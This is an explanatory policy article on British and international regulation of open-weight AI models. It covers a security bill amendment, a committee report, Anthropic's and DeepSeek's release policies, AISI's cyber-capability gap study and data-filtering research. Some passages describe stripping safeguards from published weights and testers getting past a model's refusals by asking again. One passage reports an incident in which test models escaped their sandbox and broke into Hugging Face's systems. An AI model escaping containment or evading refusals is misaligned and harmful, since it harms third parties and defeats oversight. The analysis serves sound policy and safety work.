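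On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment about AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health, and extends them to data centres. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand AI-related security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Consultation and more detailed secondary legislation were to follow.

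Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave a more alarming interpretation. According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refused. Smith also objected that ministers had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it. The article is an opinion piece opposing the clause, and the secondary legislation will determine much of the clause's effect.

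The clause could reach open-weight models through the bill's rules on suppliers. Smith's example was an energy company that builds on an open-weight model. The law might then cover the model and its developer as a critical supplier. This would be odd because the developer may not know the energy company exists and cannot make it install a safer version.

OpenUK's 2023 evidence suggests that it might want the duty to fall on the firm that supplies or runs the model for the energy company, rather than on the original publisher. OpenUK acknowledged that laws override the disclaimers in open source licences. It also distinguished the freely licensed code from the companies that sell services or supported versions of it, and said that those companies comply with the law as a matter of course.

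Smith also warned that regulatory friction was already delaying access to frontier models, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Centre found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. This lends some support to OpenUK's general case against heavy regulation. But Britain had no law specific to frontier AI, so other causes must explain the British delays, and the figures don't show what the new clause would add.

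### "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI safety in October 2026. Its first hearing had three panels, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, followed by representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI and government officials. No panel was there to speak for open source developers, the same gap OpenUK complained about in official consultation in 2023.

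The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The report identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. AISI can test models only if companies cooperate, and it cannot force a developer to disclose an incident or delay a launch. The committee wanted statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

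The eighth gap was "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release", and the committee called for stronger safeguards. Publishing weights is the clearest case of such a release. The committee wrote that open-weight models are easy to adopt and "difficult to control once released", and that their low price could embed foreign systems widely in the British economy.

OpenUK would accept much of that description, but it sees the spread of cheap foreign models mainly as an opportunity. The committee was more concerned that misuse, cyber-attacks and loss of control would outpace the government's ability to respond.

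Several of the committee's other proposals would affect open weights even without a specific rule for them. Officials could use a power to halt deployment against a hosted model at any time, but against an open-weight model only before publication. Statutory access for AISI would also matter most before release, since afterwards the institute could download the model like anyone else. If Parliament adopted both proposals, officials could in practice hold back the publication of a British model.

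The committee also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. The penalties are close to OpenUK's preference for regulating how models are used. The duty would be harder for open developers to meet, because they cannot monitor how people use their models or cut off an abusive user. How much harder would depend largely on whether the law required reasonable precautions before release or continuing control afterwards.

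The committee acknowledged that most leading models, open and closed, come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. It therefore also recommended an international convention on AI safety and invited evidence on Britain's role in securing one in 2027.

### International agreement first

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took up the international approach on 30 November. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Developers would have to keep AI under human control, be open about risks, let independent experts check their work, and keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors". The statement contained no plan for a British frontier AI bill, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had not yet passed.

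OpenUK had told the Lords that Britain should work with as many countries as possible on AI risk. But an international agreement could affect British users of open models far more than a British law would. If the US and China agreed to restrict the publication of frontier model weights, companies such as Locai would lose their supply of new models, whatever Parliament decided.

Burnham's remarks to senior MPs that day suggest that the government may be moving in this direction. The Prime Minister said developers should focus on how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", according to the transcript that the committee's chair published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An open-weight release does the opposite, because the developer cannot choose who downloads the model. Four months earlier, OpenUK had hoped that Burnham would see openness as the only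 way for Britain to regain control of its technology. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

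## The case for restricting release and where the two sides part

Most people who want limits on publishing weights agree with much of what OpenUK says about openness. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls these systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and credits them with making the market less concentrated. It also lists withholding the weights of high-risk models as a strong defence. Supporters of limits worry that a model could prove dangerous after its developer has given up control of it.

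### Losing control of a published model

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early and detailed case for restricting release in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They focused on general-purpose models that often match or beat people across a broad range of mental work. Such a model might help a non-expert obtain a biological weapon, or give attackers new ways into critical computer systems. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not this capable, but expected later ones to get closer.

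If a published model turns out to be flawed, its developer can only offer a corrected version, and a malicious user has every reason to keep the old one. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered after release could produce child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

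A published model's safeguards are also easy to remove. According to UK AISI, a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes can be enough. It can even happen by accident, as Locai found with its Welsh training. The developer cannot see misuse of a published model or ban the person responsible.

A safety test on the original model therefore shows only part of the risk. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to consider what a model could do after someone deliberately altered it, including abilities that further training might add.

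### Proposals that depend on what a model can do

The main proposals apply only to models capable enough to do serious harm. Seger and colleagues concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish "at least initially". Developers could release them in stages, or let researchers and auditors use them under supervision. They might publish the weights later if safeguards improved or society became more resilient. If voluntary standards failed, governments could turn to licensing, liability law and fines.

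In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, developed this into a system of tiers. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without ever receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

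Verified downloads rely on every approved researcher to keep the file private, and Meta's first Llama model leaked despite a similar restriction. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users lose most of what OpenUK values in open weights, including the ability to keep working if the supplier withdraws.

Anthropic set out its position on 27 July 2026 in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, since those who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, covering cyber-attacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less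 capable models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities.

A test restricts release only if someone can block the models that fail it. Amodei had already asked in June for governments to have that power, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* (2026). Mandatory testing would then work much like a government licence for the most capable models. It would probably also be harder on open developers, even with the same pass mark for everyone. The owner of a hosted model that fails could add filters and monitoring and try again, but an open developer could not rely on those protections, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

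OpenUK and Anthropic agree that a general ban would be wrong, but they disagree about compulsory testing because OpenUK preferred a code of conduct. The exemption for less capable models addresses part of OpenUK's concern about compliance costs. Cambridge's Tessera mapping model would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether Locai's models would, because Locai adapts very capable models and Amodei did not say whether an adapted model would need a new test.

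Critics also suspect Anthropic's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who thought closer scrutiny of open models risked regulatory capture. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya took a middle view: it thought a capability threshold with exemptions was the right structure, but that AI labs should not set the threshold alone. That seems sensible, since a company that sells closed models would profit from a threshold low enough to cover its competitors' open models.

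### How much risk an open model adds

OpenUK claimed that open and closed models carry largely the same risks because, although openness might help bad actors, they could generally get hold of new technology anyway. It cited the Llama leak as an example. The example is awkward, because bad actors could get Llama only after its weights leaked, while anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-4 still had to go through OpenAI's servers.

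A stronger version of OpenUK's argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. If attackers can already buy an equally capable model, publishing another may add little risk. It therefore matters how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that gap for cyber-attacks.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with difficulty ranging from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated attack on a company network. One such attack required 32 steps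 on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model's result on these simulations was its average over ten runs.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on short tasks | Result on the simulated network | Cost of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | $46 |
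| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper than Opus, which cost about $85 for a long run on either version. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. It probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

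OpenUK could reasonably find this lag reassuring. By the time a capability appears in an open model, companies have been selling it for months and defenders have had time to use it. A rule that held back one open model might only delay a capability that another developer would soon release.

UK AISI instead treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On this view, a shrinking lag is bad news, and even a temporary restriction that lengthened it would be useful.

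The lag may also understate what an open release adds, because it measures only capability, and an attacker also needs the model to comply. An attacker using a closed model has to get past its refusals, its filters and the company's monitoring. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again. For some attackers, an open model that is six months behind may therefore be more useful than the best closed one.

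In July, the best closed models were still well ahead of the best open ones. Two closed models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded, and the institute warned that its estimate could not be used to predict when open models would catch up. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 scored 32 percent to GLM-5.2's 24 percent, according to TechInformed. But it failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest closed models succeeded on 20 on average.

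The value of a few months' lag also depends on the threat. A software company can often fix a flaw in that time. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A short lag would offer little protection against such a weapon, and AISI's figures cover only cyber-attacks.

OpenUK's claim that open and closed models carry largely the same risks is hard to sustain for the most capable models, because both can enable the same attacks but only the developer of a closed model can intervene. The amount of harm in practice is much less certain. Transformer, which supports testing before release, acknowledged that there were few concrete cases of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm, although some cyber-attacks had come to light.

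### Whether openness helps defenders

OpenUK also argued that openness improves security, because "many eyes make bugs shallow". In ordinary open source software, anyone can read the code, find the faulty lines and propose a repair. But a public repair helps only the people who know they need it and install it, as OpenUK's own example shows. In 2021 researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open source component. OpenUK pointed out that the flaw went unfixed in some proprietary products because their vendors had not disclosed that the products contained Log4j.

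Models are harder to repair than software because their weights are billions of numbers, with no faulty line of code to find. Seger and colleagues noted that investigating a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money and often yields no simple fix. They accepted that openness has usually helped defenders of ordinary software more than attackers, but expected it to favour attackers as models became more capable. Outside researchers still learn a great deal from open weights, and AISI's own transparency team needs them for some of its safety research.

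Closed models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing on a cyber-security benchmark had escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. According to Mishcon de Reya, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before anyone knew which models were responsible, and OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. At the time, Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the cyber abilities they needed.

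The incident is good evidence that keeping weights private does not make a model safe, and that safeguards can hinder defenders. A defender with an open-weight model could have avoided those safeguards. Such models are now good enough to be useful. Aspen Digital reports that GLM-5.2 did well compared with leading closed models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, at half the cost.

However, the incident also illustrates the danger that supporters of restrictions describe, because the attacker was a capable model with its refusals turned down, which anyone can make from published weights. Mishcon de Reya's preferred answer was to give security professionals greater access in exchange for real accountability. That would help an established company like Hugging Face, but perhaps not a volunteer like Anil Madhavapeddy, who lost his security scanner when Anthropic withdrew Fable.

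### Filtering what a model learns

The dispute would matter less if developers could publish models whose safeguards were hard to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested one way to do this. They reasoned that an attacker would struggle to extract dangerous knowledge from a model that had never learned it.

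The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left one model's data unfiltered. For the others, they first flagged the documents, less than 10 percent of the total, that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A gentler one sent some of them to a small language model, trained to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology, and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

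The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of ability elsewhere. The researchers also simulated an attack by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and often far fewer.

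This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data, so a well-funded attacker could train the models on far more. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. The models were also far smaller and weaker than frontier models. The method may suit biology better than cyber-security, where the knowledge needed for an attack overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

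Filtering has to happen before training, so a firm that adapts someone else's model cannot add it later. British companies that use Chinese or American weights would depend on the original developer to have done it.

### What a British rule could achieve alone

Nearly all the leading open-weight models are foreign, so a British restriction on release would not cover most of the models that worry its supporters or stop an attacker in Britain from downloading them. Amodei has objected to an American ban on using foreign models because criminals would ignore a ban that law-abiding firms obeyed, and the same objection would apply to a British ban.

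Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes assessed K3 before the weights were released and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Without a rule restricting release, Britain could warn defenders in advance but had no means of preventing publication.

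The supply of open models from Chinese developers depends partly on their government. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that official support had played a substantial role in China's open-weight development and might not continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that observers had been predicting a Chinese clampdown since January 2025, but the releases had continued.

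In December 2026 DeepSeek set its own conditions for releasing model weights. Its policy covers cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will assign each model to one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
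|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model used for comparison | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the company's limits |

DeepSeek, one of the world's best-known open-weight developers, still says it is committed to open weights. But it will assess open releases separately from its hosted service and test them without the protections its servers provide. It has therefore rejected the idea that the two carry largely the same risk.

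The lowest tier applies the marginal-risk argument, since a model weaker than those already available should add little danger. But every release raises the standard for comparison, so releasing a model that needs special approval today could make the release of an equally dangerous one routine next year. DeepSeek may have anticipated this problem. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that the company's risk assessments must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. The strictest tier may also rarely apply while open models trail closed ones by several months.

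The policy is voluntary, and DeepSeek can change it. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own management and teams. DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, but it promises to publish a summary of its test results, including any external ones, with each model.

Amodei accepted that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too. DeepSeek's policy makes that a little more plausible. It also gives British officials a specific request to make, which is to see the safety margins that the company now keeps private.
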